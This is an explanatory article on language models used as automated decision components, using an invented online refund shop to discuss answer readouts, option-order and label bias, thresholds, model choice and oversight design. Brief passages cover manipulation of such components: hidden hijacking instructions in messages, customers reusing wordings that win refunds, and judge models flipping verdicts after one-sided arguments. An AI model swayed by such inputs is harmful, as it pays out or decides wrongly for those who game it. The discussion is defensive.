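# Language models as automated decision-makers: how reliability varies with task, model and size, and what testing before deployment must show

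## How a language model makes decisions inside software

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Most people know these models as chatbots, which write replies for a person to read. Companies and public bodies also use them less visibly, in software that sends a model a question with a few permitted answers (for example, is this message abusive, which department should get this ticket, or does this customer get a refund) and then acts on the answer. A decision component is a language model in software whose answer triggers an action without a person approving each case.

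A decision component differs from a chatbot or an adviser because nobody approves its output before it takes effect. A chatbot's user can ignore a bad reply, and a claims handler can overrule a model's recommendation. When a decision component gets a refund wrong, the money leaves the account before anyone checks the decision, and often nobody checks it at all.

Vendors now sell this as a product. In October 2026 OpenAI opened its Decisions API, a service for such questions, to all developers. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) lists typical questions: how to classify an input, where to route a request and which action to take next. Box, a document-storage company, uses the service to route business documents and sends less confident cases to human reviewers, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a news item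 that relays OpenAI's announcement. Box reports that, in a test on 30 insurance certificates, routing was about five times faster at the same accuracy.

The example throughout is an invented online shop that receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Its component answers each request with approve, deny or escalate, where escalate means that a member of staff decides. Under the shop's policy, 8,000 of these customers are entitled to a refund and 2,000 are not. The average refund is €40.

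Real policies can be ambiguous. Amazon's allows returns of items in "unused condition", but it is unclear whether a kettle that has been boiled once qualifies. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 400 return scenarios built around such gaps. The models could choose a refund, denial, escalation or one of several other outcomes, and all four chose the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios. Human annotators who saw only the tasks and the policy also disagreed substantially, so the shop has to decide what it wants in such cases before anyone can call an answer wrong.

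### One decision, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle leaks. The shop's software combines the message, the order date, the delivery date, the price and the relevant policy paragraph into one text for the model. The model receives no other information about the case. If the software leaves out the delivery date, the model will misjudge late returns, and switching to a better model will not fix the problem.

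The software then adds the options, each with a name and ideally a definition: "approve" if the item is faulty or unused and the request came within 30 days of delivery, "deny" if the policy rules the refund out, and "escalate" if the record is incomplete or the policy does not settle the matter. The model processes the whole text and produces an answer. Ordinary code reads that answer and calls the payment system, sends a refusal or puts the case in a staff queue. This code does not evaluate the request itself, so it will pay out whenever the answer is "approve", however odd the request was.

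Before the software can act on the model's answer and make a payment, it has to determine what that answer was. It can parse the text the model has written or look up the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted options.

### Reading the answer from text

The shop can ask for a short reply in JSON, a standard notation of named fields and values, and have a parser look for the field "decision". Models don't always follow the format. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a set of format rules in the prompt. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed the check. In 681 of the failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in the markup used to display code in a chat window. Removing the markup fixed only 48% of these, because the others also broke another rule, mostly a limit on field length. A refund component should fail less often, because Verma's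 rules were far stricter than a choice of one word out of three, and the study left out constrained decoding, in which the software blocks any token (a word or fragment of a word) that would break the format.

Constrained decoding does not remove the problem entirely. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) covers 26 models running in a JSON mode and still lists truncated and malformed replies among the faults. In another fault it lists, the model writes "datamodellename" where the program expects "datamodelname", so the lookup returns nothing and no error appears. In the refund shop, the result would then depend on the program's default, which perhaps nobody chose carefully. If the program treats everything other than "approve" as a refusal, a misspelt field name costs a customer the refund. Sending unreadable replies to staff is a safer default.

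Models differ in how often they produce output that software cannot parse. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), 19 of 21 models produced unparseable JSON for fewer than 2% of text records, while GPT-OSS 20B did so for 13.2% of 5,000 text records. Correct formatting is also poor evidence that the values are correct. Even models whose replies had the required structure more than 97% of the time got 17–31% of individual values wrong.

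### Reading the answer from probabilities

Software can get a decision from a model without having it generate text. Before a model emits a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software can look up only the tokens that stand for permitted options. For example, if A means approve, B deny and C escalate, the model might give them probabilities of 0.62, 0.20 and 0.15, with the remaining 0.03 spread over all other tokens. Dividing each of the three by their sum, 0.97, gives 0.64, 0.21 and 0.15. The software then picks the most probable option, so the decision is always one of the three and comes with its probability relative to the others.

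In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) read two models this way across 37 datasets. They told the models to reply with only an option code. The median probability on valid codes was 0.997 for one model and 1.000 for the other, so the division discarded very little probability.

Deußer and colleagues used two models, Qwen3.8-27B, with 27.8 billion parameters, and Gemma-4-E4B, with 8.0 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and "model size" means how many of them a model has. At two bytes each, the parameters of these models take up about 56 and 16 gigabytes of memory, which is one reason a shop might prefer a small model. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and then run, compress or retrain the model. Whoever runs such a model can see its exact probabilities, while a company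 that rents a model over the internet sees only what the provider passes on. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so describing their size takes two figures. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active per token.

Several vendors also offer decision models, such as TypeSafe's Jev. These models return a probability for each option the caller supplies and write no free text. OpenAI's guide to its service, *Decisions*, lists three uses: checking a condition, selecting from fixed options, and scoring against a rubric. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) asked the OpenAI service whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals and got back one line of data with a probability of 0.0.

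The answer with the highest probability can differ from the one the model would have written. Early instruction-tuned models often began a reply with "My answer is" or a refusal, so the probabilities at the first token described the opening of a sentence. *My Answer is C* (2024) documented the mismatch, and *Look at the Text* (2024) measured it on the exam-style test MMLU. Gemma-7B scored 30.2 by first-token probability and 50.8 by its written answers, while Mistral-7B scored about 53 either way. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 papers, describes a more recent experiment in which the two readouts agreed every time the written answer was a valid option. That is reassuring for models that keep to the requested format, and an organization can check its own model by running both readouts on a few hundred past cases. The probability readout also gives the model no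 chance to work through the case in writing before it answers.

### Names and order of the options

Whichever readout the shop uses, the answer can depend on irrelevant features of the list, such as the order of the options. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and had models write their choice directly. Accuracy varied with position by 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The variation does not shrink steadily with size, since it was 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 12.1 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. When models reasoned step by step before answering, it fell to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but did not change for GPT-5.2.

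On short, practical classification tasks, the order of the options can have almost no effect. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B changed between 0 and 2.4% of its answers when the options were rotated, whereas Laya, a small open decision model, changed up to 31.7%. The problem can be reduced without retraining by running the case once for every rotation of the list, averaging the results and correcting for the model's bias toward certain labels. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports that this lowered the share of changed answers from 33% to between 14% and 18%. With three refund options, it requires three runs per request.

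The names of the answer options can cause more errors than their order. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 1,200 yes/no questions with written definitions for each answer and swapped the definitions, so that "yes" meant "no". A model that follows the definitions should switch names and keep its decision. Laya's decision flipped in 76.9% of cases and Jev's in 32.5%. When the answers were named 0 and 1, the figures were 6.5% and 2.1%. Every output was formally valid, so no format check would have caught the error. Developers would rarely create such a mismatch on purpose, but they can easily do so by rewording a question without changing the answer names. For example, "yes" to "does this request need attention?" and "yes" to "is this request fine?" lead to opposite actions.

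Neutral names help when there are two options, but they do not always help when there are more. When Sun and colleagues replaced meaningful names with letters in questions with three to sixteen options, Laya's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%. Numeric names can also clash with the content of a question. Deußer and colleagues stopped using numeric names after the code "36" appeared among the options of a question about the element with atomic number 36.

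### Four roles and what an error costs in each

Tang and Zheng sort decision components by what happens to their answers. The simplest role is to replace one step in a fixed pipeline, such as filing each incoming message under refunds, deliveries or complaints. A mistake puts one message in the wrong queue, where somebody will probably notice it, and the monthly damage is roughly the number of mistakes times the damage each one does. The refund component also has this role, but its mistakes move money.

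A controller makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight duties for a refund agent at an online retailer, including verifying the customer, looking up the order before judging it, reading the policy for that item and refunding exactly the authorised amount. If an agent performs each duty correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes all eight correctly in about 85% of cases. The assumption of independence is generous, because an agent that looks up the wrong order can follow every later rule and still refund the wrong purchase.

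A model acting as a judge checks what another model or a person has produced. The judges in *trajectory-judge* receive the same list of duties and a record of what the agent did. A judge moves no money itself, so when it approves bad work, the harm comes from the trust others place in it. For example, the shop may have stopped its spot checks because it had the judge.

The last role Tang and Zheng describe is the measurement instrument, whose answers become data. The shop might have a component label a year of requests by reason for return and then count the labels. A single wrong label does no harm, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a consistent bias distorts the count. In a study of road-crash reports that Tang and Zheng review, the estimated prevalence of the coded features was 4.8% based on Jev's probabilities and 2.7% based on human judgments. A safety budget set in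 proportion to the model's figure would be nearly twice as large as one based on the human judgments.

### Accuracy, errors and thresholds

Accuracy is the share of cases that a component decides correctly. Accuracy alone can make a component look better than it is. If the refund component approved every request, it would decide 8,000 out of 10,000 correctly, an accuracy of 80%, but it would also pay €80,000 a month to people who were not entitled to a refund.

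It therefore helps to count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, judged 100 plans for stacking blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones, so it was 61% accurate overall but nearly useless as a safeguard. For the shop, leaving escalation aside, 95% accuracy means 500 errors a month. If 400 of them are wrong approvals, the shop loses €16,000 and refuses 100 customers money it owes them. If only 100 are wrong approvals, it loses €4,000 but refuses 400 customers.

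Confidence is the probability that a component assigns to its answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches actual accuracy. If a component is well calibrated, about 800 of 1,000 answers given at 80% confidence should be right. A threshold is the confidence above which the software acts on an answer. Answers below it can go to a person or a stronger model, which is called deferral.

The costs of errors and reviews determine where to set a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a request is valid, and suppose that a wrong approval costs a shop €40, a wrong refusal costs €10 in complaints and lost custom, and a staff review costs €4. Approval costs an average of 40 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the cost of a review when *p* is above 0.9. Refusal costs an average of 10 × *p*, which is less than the cost of a review when *p* is below 0.4. The shop should therefore approve requests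 above 0.9, deny those below 0.4 and escalate the rest, provided that staff decide correctly and the probabilities are accurate, so that 90% of requests scored at 0.9 are valid. If only 80% of those requests are valid, approving them costs an average of €8 each, twice as much as a review.

Many developers never do this calculation. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, written with Hamel Husain, notes that people leave the threshold at the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 116 messages, some of which contained hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. Jev gave an attack a higher probability than a harmless message about 98% of the time. At a threshold of 0.5, every message it flagged was an attack, but it missed half of the attacks.

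## Four views on when to trust a model with a decision

Before the shop can set thresholds, it has to choose a model and decide how much money the model's answers can affect. Engineers and researchers give conflicting advice. One group would buy the strongest model. A second would first test several models on the shop's past requests. A third thinks refund decisions are so repetitive that a small or purpose-built model will do. A fourth would start with the software around the model and limit the damage any model could cause.

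### Capability first

People who put capability first expect a model's skills to improve together. A model that is better at mathematics and programming should also be better at applying a returns policy, because all three draw on the same general understanding. In their view, the shop should use the strongest model it can afford and put its effort into the prompt.

Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, reject this view but call it the most popular objection to small models. In the strict form they give it, a large model will always do better than a small one of the same generation on any language task, however narrow. One argument for it rests on scaling laws, the regular improvement in a model's predictions as developers increase its size, training data and computation. Another is the hypothesis that only large models have the capacity to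 form a "semantic hub", a shared internal representation that lets a model apply what it learned in one language or field to another.

Scaling laws do not show that the stronger model is always the better choice. They describe average error over a large body of text, and that average can improve while the answers to one kind of question get worse. This does not rule out the more modest claim that the stronger model is the better bet for a buyer who knows nothing else. *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing* (Haase, Mendling and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for that claim. The study tested eleven models on ten everyday office tasks, and GPT-4o, one of the large commercial models of the time, did best overall. However, GPT-4o was also one of the three models that graded the work.

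When a large model does badly on a simple task, a defender of this view can blame the prompt, sometimes correctly. In one experiment, asking for brief answers closed part of the gap between large models and the smaller ones that had outperformed them. But if every failure counts as a prompting error, no result can count against the view. A fairer comparison would spend the same effort on each model's prompt, using one set of cases, and then score the models on new cases. If a weaker model still won, capability first would be wrong about that task. The prompting defence also gives the shop a reason to test, since it has no other way to learn whether its own prompt is bad.

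### Task first

People who put the task first think that a model's size and general rank don't predict well enough how it will do on a particular decision, so they would test every candidate on cases from that decision before choosing. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, advise organizations that deploy agents to build internal evaluations around their own context and data. An agent here is a program in which a model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. They criticize published scores because an average success rate does not show whether an agent gives the same result twice, copes with a reworded instruction or signals when it is likely to be wrong.

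Haase and colleagues also asked when a smaller model that runs on an organization's own machines is good enough. They found that smaller models such as Gemma-3 and Phi-4 did well on most of the office tasks. Most models had more trouble developing ideas than summarizing or rewriting a text.

*Jev-ToM* (2026) draws a similar lesson about decision models from several independent evaluations, in which results varied with the subject and the set of permitted answers. It recommends testing on both the intended subject and the intended answers. A test in which the refund component could only approve or deny would therefore be weak evidence about a version that can also escalate.

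The view depends on model rankings differing enough between tasks to matter. If the same model came first on refunds, message routing and abuse detection for nearly every organization, separate tests would be a waste of money. If staff label 500 past requests at €4 each, the test costs the shop €2,000, as much as 50 wrong approvals. Suppose the test leads the shop to a model that wrongly approves 5 fewer requests in every 1,000. With 10,000 requests a month, the shop would avoid 50 wrong approvals and recover the money in one month. A shop with 200 requests a month would need more than four years, and it might reasonably follow the capability-first advice and buy the strongest model.

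### Specialise

The refund component answers the same question 10,000 times a month, so a shop that rents the strongest model for this task pays for many abilities it does not use, such as writing poems or fixing programs. Belcak and colleagues argue that small models are powerful enough for most steps inside agents, and are easier to operate and cheaper. They call a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 covered most models below 10 billion parameters.

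They mainly argue that developers already use an agent's prompts and code to confine a large model to a small part of what it can do, so a small model with extra training on that part (fine-tuning) should suffice. Fine-tuning can also teach the model the single output format that the program expects. If a task is too complex for a small model, developers can often break it into simpler ones.

Belcak and colleagues also describe how to switch from a large model to small ones. The organization records the large model's requests and answers, removes personal data, groups similar requests and fine-tunes a small model for each group. It repeats the process as new data arrive. They suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples for fine-tuning, or one to ten months of the shop's requests.

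But the recorded answers come from the large model, and some of them are wrong. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, warns that when developers use a larger model to train or grade a decision model, its errors can carry over. If the shop's large model has been approving late returns, the small one will learn to approve them too. It will also look accurate if the shop scores it against the same records, so staff have to check the recorded answers for at least the test cases.

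The evidence that small models are powerful enough has a further weakness. Belcak and colleagues rely largely on published scores for commonsense reasoning, programming, tool use and instruction following, yet they also complain that developers of small models pay too much attention to general benchmarks. If general scores are a poor guide to performance on narrow tasks, they are weak evidence that a small model can handle refunds.

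A smaller model saves the shop little money on refunds. Belcak and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. At one cent per request, the large model would cost the shop €100 a month and the small one between €3 and €10. Three additional wrong approvals a month, at €40 each, would cancel the saving. At the same prices, a company that sorts a million messages a month would save at least €9,000 with the small model, and a misfiled message would cost it almost nothing.

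The founder of TypeSafe, which makes decision models, argues in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that a model that is right 95% of the time cannot automate a task unless it also indicates which answers belong to the other 5%. TypeSafe designed Jev's probabilities to do this, and the surrounding code limits what an answer can lead to. Microsoft released a competitor in October 2026 that outperforms both ordinary language models and other decision models on structured decisions, according to *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026). Speed is another attraction of decision models, because an agent may make many small decisions in a row. Smith notes that a 100-millisecond delay on each of 20 decisions adds two seconds to the job.

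These companies sell the models they recommend, and "purpose-built" can mean less than it seems to. Microsoft made its model by further training Qwen3.5-9B, a general open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. Tang and Zheng reviewed early studies and found no evidence that the decision-model interface itself improves accuracy over reading option probabilities from a comparable ordinary model. They also found that Jev was still less accurate on harder tasks. The training data and the underlying model seem to matter more than the interface.

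A component with three possible answers is easier to test than a chatbot, since each answer is either right or wrong. But customers can still write anything they like, however narrow the question. A permitted answer can also be wrong, as Sun and colleagues showed by swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no". The case for specialising would fail for refunds if a small model handled routine requests but made expensive mistakes on unusual ones that a larger model got right.

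### System first

People who put the system first doubt that any test of a model alone can justify trusting it with a decision. They would limit the model's authority and design the surrounding software on the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong. Samani and Atkeson point out that engineers have long built dependable systems from noisy sensors and faulty programs by adjusting how much the system relies on each part. They identify six ways to do this with a language model, which might look as follows in the refund shop.

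| What changes | Example in the refund shop | What the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment: who decides | Staff decide requests above €200 and the model decides the rest | Another decision-maker |
| Influence: how much weight the answer gets | The shop combines the model's score with the customer's return history | Other relevant information |
| Invocation: when to ask the model | Fixed rules settle unopened returns, so the model never sees them | A way to proceed without the model |
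| Oversight: whether to check an answer before using it | Staff check some approvals before payment | A way to check answers |
| Persistence: whether an earlier answer still stands | The shop cancels an approved refund if the returned parcel is empty | A way to withdraw the approval |
| Latitude: which options the model may choose | Code prevents the model from approving more than €100 | A limit that does not depend on the model |

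The block-stacking experiment with GPT-4 shows how much the surrounding system can matter. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. A validator, an ordinary program that checks plans against the rules of the puzzle, rejected the invalid ones and returned feedback. After GPT-4 revised them, 88 of the 100 plans were valid. The remaining 12 did no harm because the robot carries out only plans that the validator has accepted. GPT-4 could not have replaced the validator, since it accepted most invalid plans when it judged them.

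The shop can write a validator for parts of its policy. Code can check that the order exists, that the request came within 30 days and that the shop has not already refunded the purchase, but not whether the kettle really leaks.

Where no such check exists, Samani and Atkeson suggest bounding the risk statistically. They describe KnowNo, a robot planner that scores several possible actions and asks a person for help when more than one remains plausible. The shop could do the same, using past requests with known correct outcomes to set a cut-off that the correct option exceeded in about 95% of cases. For a new request, the software would keep every option above the cut-off, act if only one remained and otherwise ask staff. The correct option would be missing from those kept in about 5% of cases, provided that new requests resemble the old ones.

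That condition fails when people adapt to the system. A customer who finds a wording that reliably produces a refund can reuse and share it, so an error that was rare in the test can become common. Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. To prevent data theft, he would remove a capability the attack needs, usually the ability to send information out. A refund component has to read messages from strangers, but it does not need to send emails.

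In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that risk grows as people give up more control. They distinguish five levels of autonomy. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model is a "router" that chooses between branches people have written. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance.

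The refund component is a router, so it is far less autonomous than the systems that Mitchell and colleagues argue should not be built. Their argument still applies in a weaker form, because a router's errors affect what happens next, and the consequences would grow if the shop later let the model choose the refund amount or issue the payment itself. They reached their conclusion by categorizing the benefits and risks described in research, product material and news reports. They explain how harm can spread, but they give no failure rate for any level of autonomy.

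Without such figures, an organisation can easily spend too much on human control. On the month's 10,000 requests, a component that is 95% accurate, with 100 wrong approvals and 400 wrong refusals, causes losses of €8,000. Having staff review every request would prevent those losses but cost €40,000, five times as much. Evidence that tested models rarely make costly errors in real use, or that checks cost more than they save, would count against putting the system first.

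Samani and Atkeson avoid this problem by basing each change in reliance on an estimate of the model's reliability. They acknowledge that studies of the approach are still limited. The estimate also needs constant updating, since a shop that stops checking approvals will not notice if they get worse. The shop can keep checking a random 2% of approvals, so that each error staff find represents about 50 errors among all approvals.

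### Combining the views

A shop can follow much of this advice at once. It could cap refunds in code and test a small and a large model on the same 500 past requests, even if it expects the large one to do better. People who think size matters can still test models on each task.

Advocates of small models usually recommend keeping a large one available too. Belcak and colleagues favour systems that mix the two, and *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgments. JetBrains' *Introducing Mellum2* describes the company's specialised model as a fast component that handles frequent tasks alongside larger reasoning models. This arrangement helps only if the larger model gets right what the smaller one got wrong, and Tang and Zheng warn that it may instead repeat the smaller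 model's confident errors.

Developers can also test specialised models on each task. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe provides software for comparing Jev with other language models on the same questions, and developers can use their own data to decide when a person should review an answer. Smith gives buyers of decision models similar advice and adds that people should continue to oversee consequential decisions.

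The views conflict when time and money are short. A shop with €2,000 to spend may have to choose between labelling past requests, renting a stronger model and writing better checks. The best choice depends on several facts.

### The factual questions that divide them

The most basic question is how much the choice of model changes the decisions. If all plausible candidates decided almost every request the same way, the shop could choose by price. Equal accuracy is not enough evidence of this, because two models that are both 95% accurate can make entirely different mistakes. They would then disagree on 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 requests, and the choice of model would determine which customers lose out.

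It is hard to settle whether size predicts performance. Many of the comparisons that Belcak and colleagues cite set a new small model against an older large one, and a small model from 2025 can beat a large one from 2023 because training methods have improved. The strict capability-first claim, however, concerns models of the same generation. The clearest evidence against it would be inverse scaling (larger models doing worse than smaller ones on the same task) among models that differ in little except size.

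General benchmark scores might be a better guide than size, since they measure what a model can do. But a score that separates strong models from weak ones can still be useless to a buyer choosing among strong ones. The shop would never consider the weakest models, so it needs to know whether a lead of two or three points among the top candidates predicts better refund decisions.

Rabanser and colleagues found that models' reliability improved only modestly over 18 months, even though their accuracy rose substantially. Inconsistency matters because it gives persistent customers an advantage. If a component approves an invalid request for money 30% of the time and its answers are independent, a customer who submits the request three times has a 66% chance of getting the money.

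Specialised models and systems that defer to staff both depend on confidence tending to be lower when an answer is wrong. If it is, the shop can catch many errors by reviewing the small share of requests with the lowest confidence. If a model is just as confident when it is wrong, no confidence threshold will separate errors from correct answers, and the shop will need another kind of check.

Finally, people disagree about how much testing is enough. Rabanser and colleagues think unpredictable errors remain a problem in high-stakes autonomous work until accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. To be 95% confident that a component is at least 99.9% accurate, the shop would have to test it on about 3,000 representative cases without an error. For 99.999%, it would need about 300,000 cases, as many requests as it receives in 30 months.

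## How much the choice of model changes the outcome

Two equally accurate models can still lead to different decisions for many customers, because they may make different mistakes. The less these mistakes overlap, the more customers are affected by the choice of model.

### Equal accuracy and different decisions

If the refund component can only approve or deny, two models that are each wrong on 8% of requests can disagree on anywhere from 0% of requests, if they make the same errors, to 16%, if their errors never overlap. In general, two such models with error rates *a* and *b* disagree on *a* + *b* − 2*c* of requests, where *c* is the share that both get wrong. If the errors are unrelated, *c* is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, and the models disagree on 14.7% of requests, which is about 1,470 of the shop's 10,000 each month.

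With a third option, escalate, the maximum is still 16%, because two models can disagree only if at least one is wrong. They can now also disagree when both are wrong, for example if one denies a valid request and the other escalates it.

The shop can measure how often the two models disagree by running both on the same past requests, before staff have labelled any of them. If there are only two possible answers, one model must be wrong whenever they differ, so a disagreement rate of 10% means that their average error rate is at least 5%. A low disagreement rate doesn't show that the models are accurate, since both may give the same wrong answer.

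### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Differences between models also matter when their answers are used as data rather than acted on individually. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran 18 models, with several prompts each, on 37 labelling tasks from published social science and collected 13 million labels. The tasks included recognising humour and deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing.

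They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran the same regression on the human labels and on a model's labels, and checked whether the difference between the two groups being compared was statistically significant at the 5% level. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if its labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels did, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference and one for those where they did.

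GPT-4o had the lowest risk, at 31%, and Llama-3.2-1B had the highest, at 50%. Labels assigned at random would have given 53%, so the smallest models were barely better than chance. Larger models generally did better, but with diminishing returns. For Llama models, the risk fell by 14 points from 1 to 8 billion parameters and by another 5 from 8 to 70 billion.

The task affected the risk of a wrong conclusion more than the model did. The risk was as low as 5% for humour, but for some models it exceeded 65% on political ideology, factual accuracy and framing (which aspect of an issue a text emphasises). In a statistical analysis of what predicted wrong conclusions, the task accounted for 21% of the explained variation, labelling accuracy for 8% and the identity of the model for under 3%. The last figure understates the model's influence, because the model also affects labelling accuracy. All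 the factors together explained only 15% of the total variation, so it was hard to predict which conclusions would be wrong.

High accuracy did not rule out wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a measure that combines missed and false labels, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Suppose the refund shop receives 1,000 returns from each of two suppliers, and 10% of each supplier's returns are really faulty. If the model wrongly marks another 30 of the first supplier's returns as faulty, perhaps because its customers use the word "leak" loosely, the measured fault rates become 13% and 10%. That difference is statistically significant, and the shop may drop a supplier that did nothing wrong, although 98.5% of the labels are correct.

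Baumann and colleagues also asked how often someone could get a false positive by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. The choice mattered even among the seven best models, whose average risk varied only from 31% to 35%. Some combination of these models and prompts gave a false positive for 70% of such hypotheses.

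The researchers tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. One was to pick the model that did best on a human-labelled sample. This lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o, which was already the best choice in 49% of cases. Testing models for each task was therefore only modestly better than using a strong model by default.

Using only human labels, even though there were fewer of them, often worked better than adding model labels. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–38% when uncorrected model labels filled in the rest of the data. Two statistical methods that use the human sample to correct for the model's bias also reduced false positives, one of them to the intended 5%, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the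 overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

The researchers treated the human labels as correct and had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. When a result is close to the cut-off for statistical significance, a small difference can reverse the conclusion, so a 31% risk does not mean that 31% of the labels were wrong.

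### Moderation, legal disputes and health programmes

In content moderation, a model's answer determines whether a post stays up. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems, including general models such as GPT-4o and dedicated moderation services, on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences about 125 social groups. The same sentence often received very different hate-speech scores. The systems agreed more on groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than on groups defined by education, class or interests. Some flagged a slur even in a friendly sentence, while others took the context into account. A platform that changes its moderation model may therefore change which groups it protects without rewriting its rules. Because the test sentences were artificial, the study does not show how often the systems would disagree on a real platform's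 posts.

Refund decisions are also difficult because some customers argue their case better than others. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, examined how much skill in arguing matters in legal disputes. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups (different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning) decided who should win. The researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference.

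The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. The researchers also swapped the order of the two arguments. In a separate trial, they gave the judge only an argument against the verdict it had reached from the facts alone. The table shows results for six of the judges.

| Judge model | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Verdict flips when the arguments swap places | Verdict flips after a one-sided argument |
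|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

*Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last two columns. Both Gemini and Claude had the larger of two reasoning budgets.

GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the arguments swapped places. Suttle and Lillis suggest that it often couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one, which made its verdicts partly random. A buyer looking only at the first column would miss this and might pick GPT-5-nano as the judge that clever advocates influence least.

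The last column is the most relevant to the shop, because a refund component usually receives only the customer's side. The models differed most in this column, from 7% to 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of cases when given the opposing argument in a fresh prompt, but in 55% when the prompt also included its earlier answer. A shop that lets customers reply to a refusal in the same conversation should test that situation separately. Experienced judges had disagreed on these cases, so arguments will probably have less effect on a request that the policy clearly settles.

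A model can also affect decisions indirectly, by producing data that another program learns from. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models predict how users of health programmes would respond to particular messages or exercises. Three of the programmes helped people quit smoking and one supported mental well-being. Another program learned from the predictions which action to take for each user, and the researchers tested its choices in simulations based on real users.

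No model was best throughout, though Llama-3.3-70B was usually among the best. In a programme that decided when to add feedback from a person, its predictions led to choices about as good as those learned from real data. In the well-being programme, the ranking depended on what the researchers measured. Llama-3.3-70B's predictions again led to the best choices of any model, but it was among the worst at predicting how users' condition would change. Many of the differences between models were uncertain, because rewording the prompt changed the results enough for the models' ranges to overlap.

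### Two systems in which the model hardly mattered

Other researchers have swapped the model inside a working system and seen little change. *PiLLar* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes software that matches the columns of two tables with different layouts. For example, one football table has separate columns for home shots and away shots, while the other has one column for the name of each statistic and another for its value. The software must work out which columns of the first table to combine before it can match the two.

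Across the eight models tested, which included OpenAI's o3 and several open-weight models, accuracy fell only slightly as the models got smaller. The smallest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active per token. The open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones.

In this system the model only suggests which columns to combine. Ordinary code then combines them, compares the result with the target table and scores it on the column names and, for numerical columns, the values. The model criticises and revises its suggestion, and the search continues from the more promising attempts. In 5% of steps the code instead changes one column at random, so the search can reach combinations that the model would never suggest. Two rounds raised average accuracy from 76% to 88%. Accuracy fell when the model took part in the scoring.

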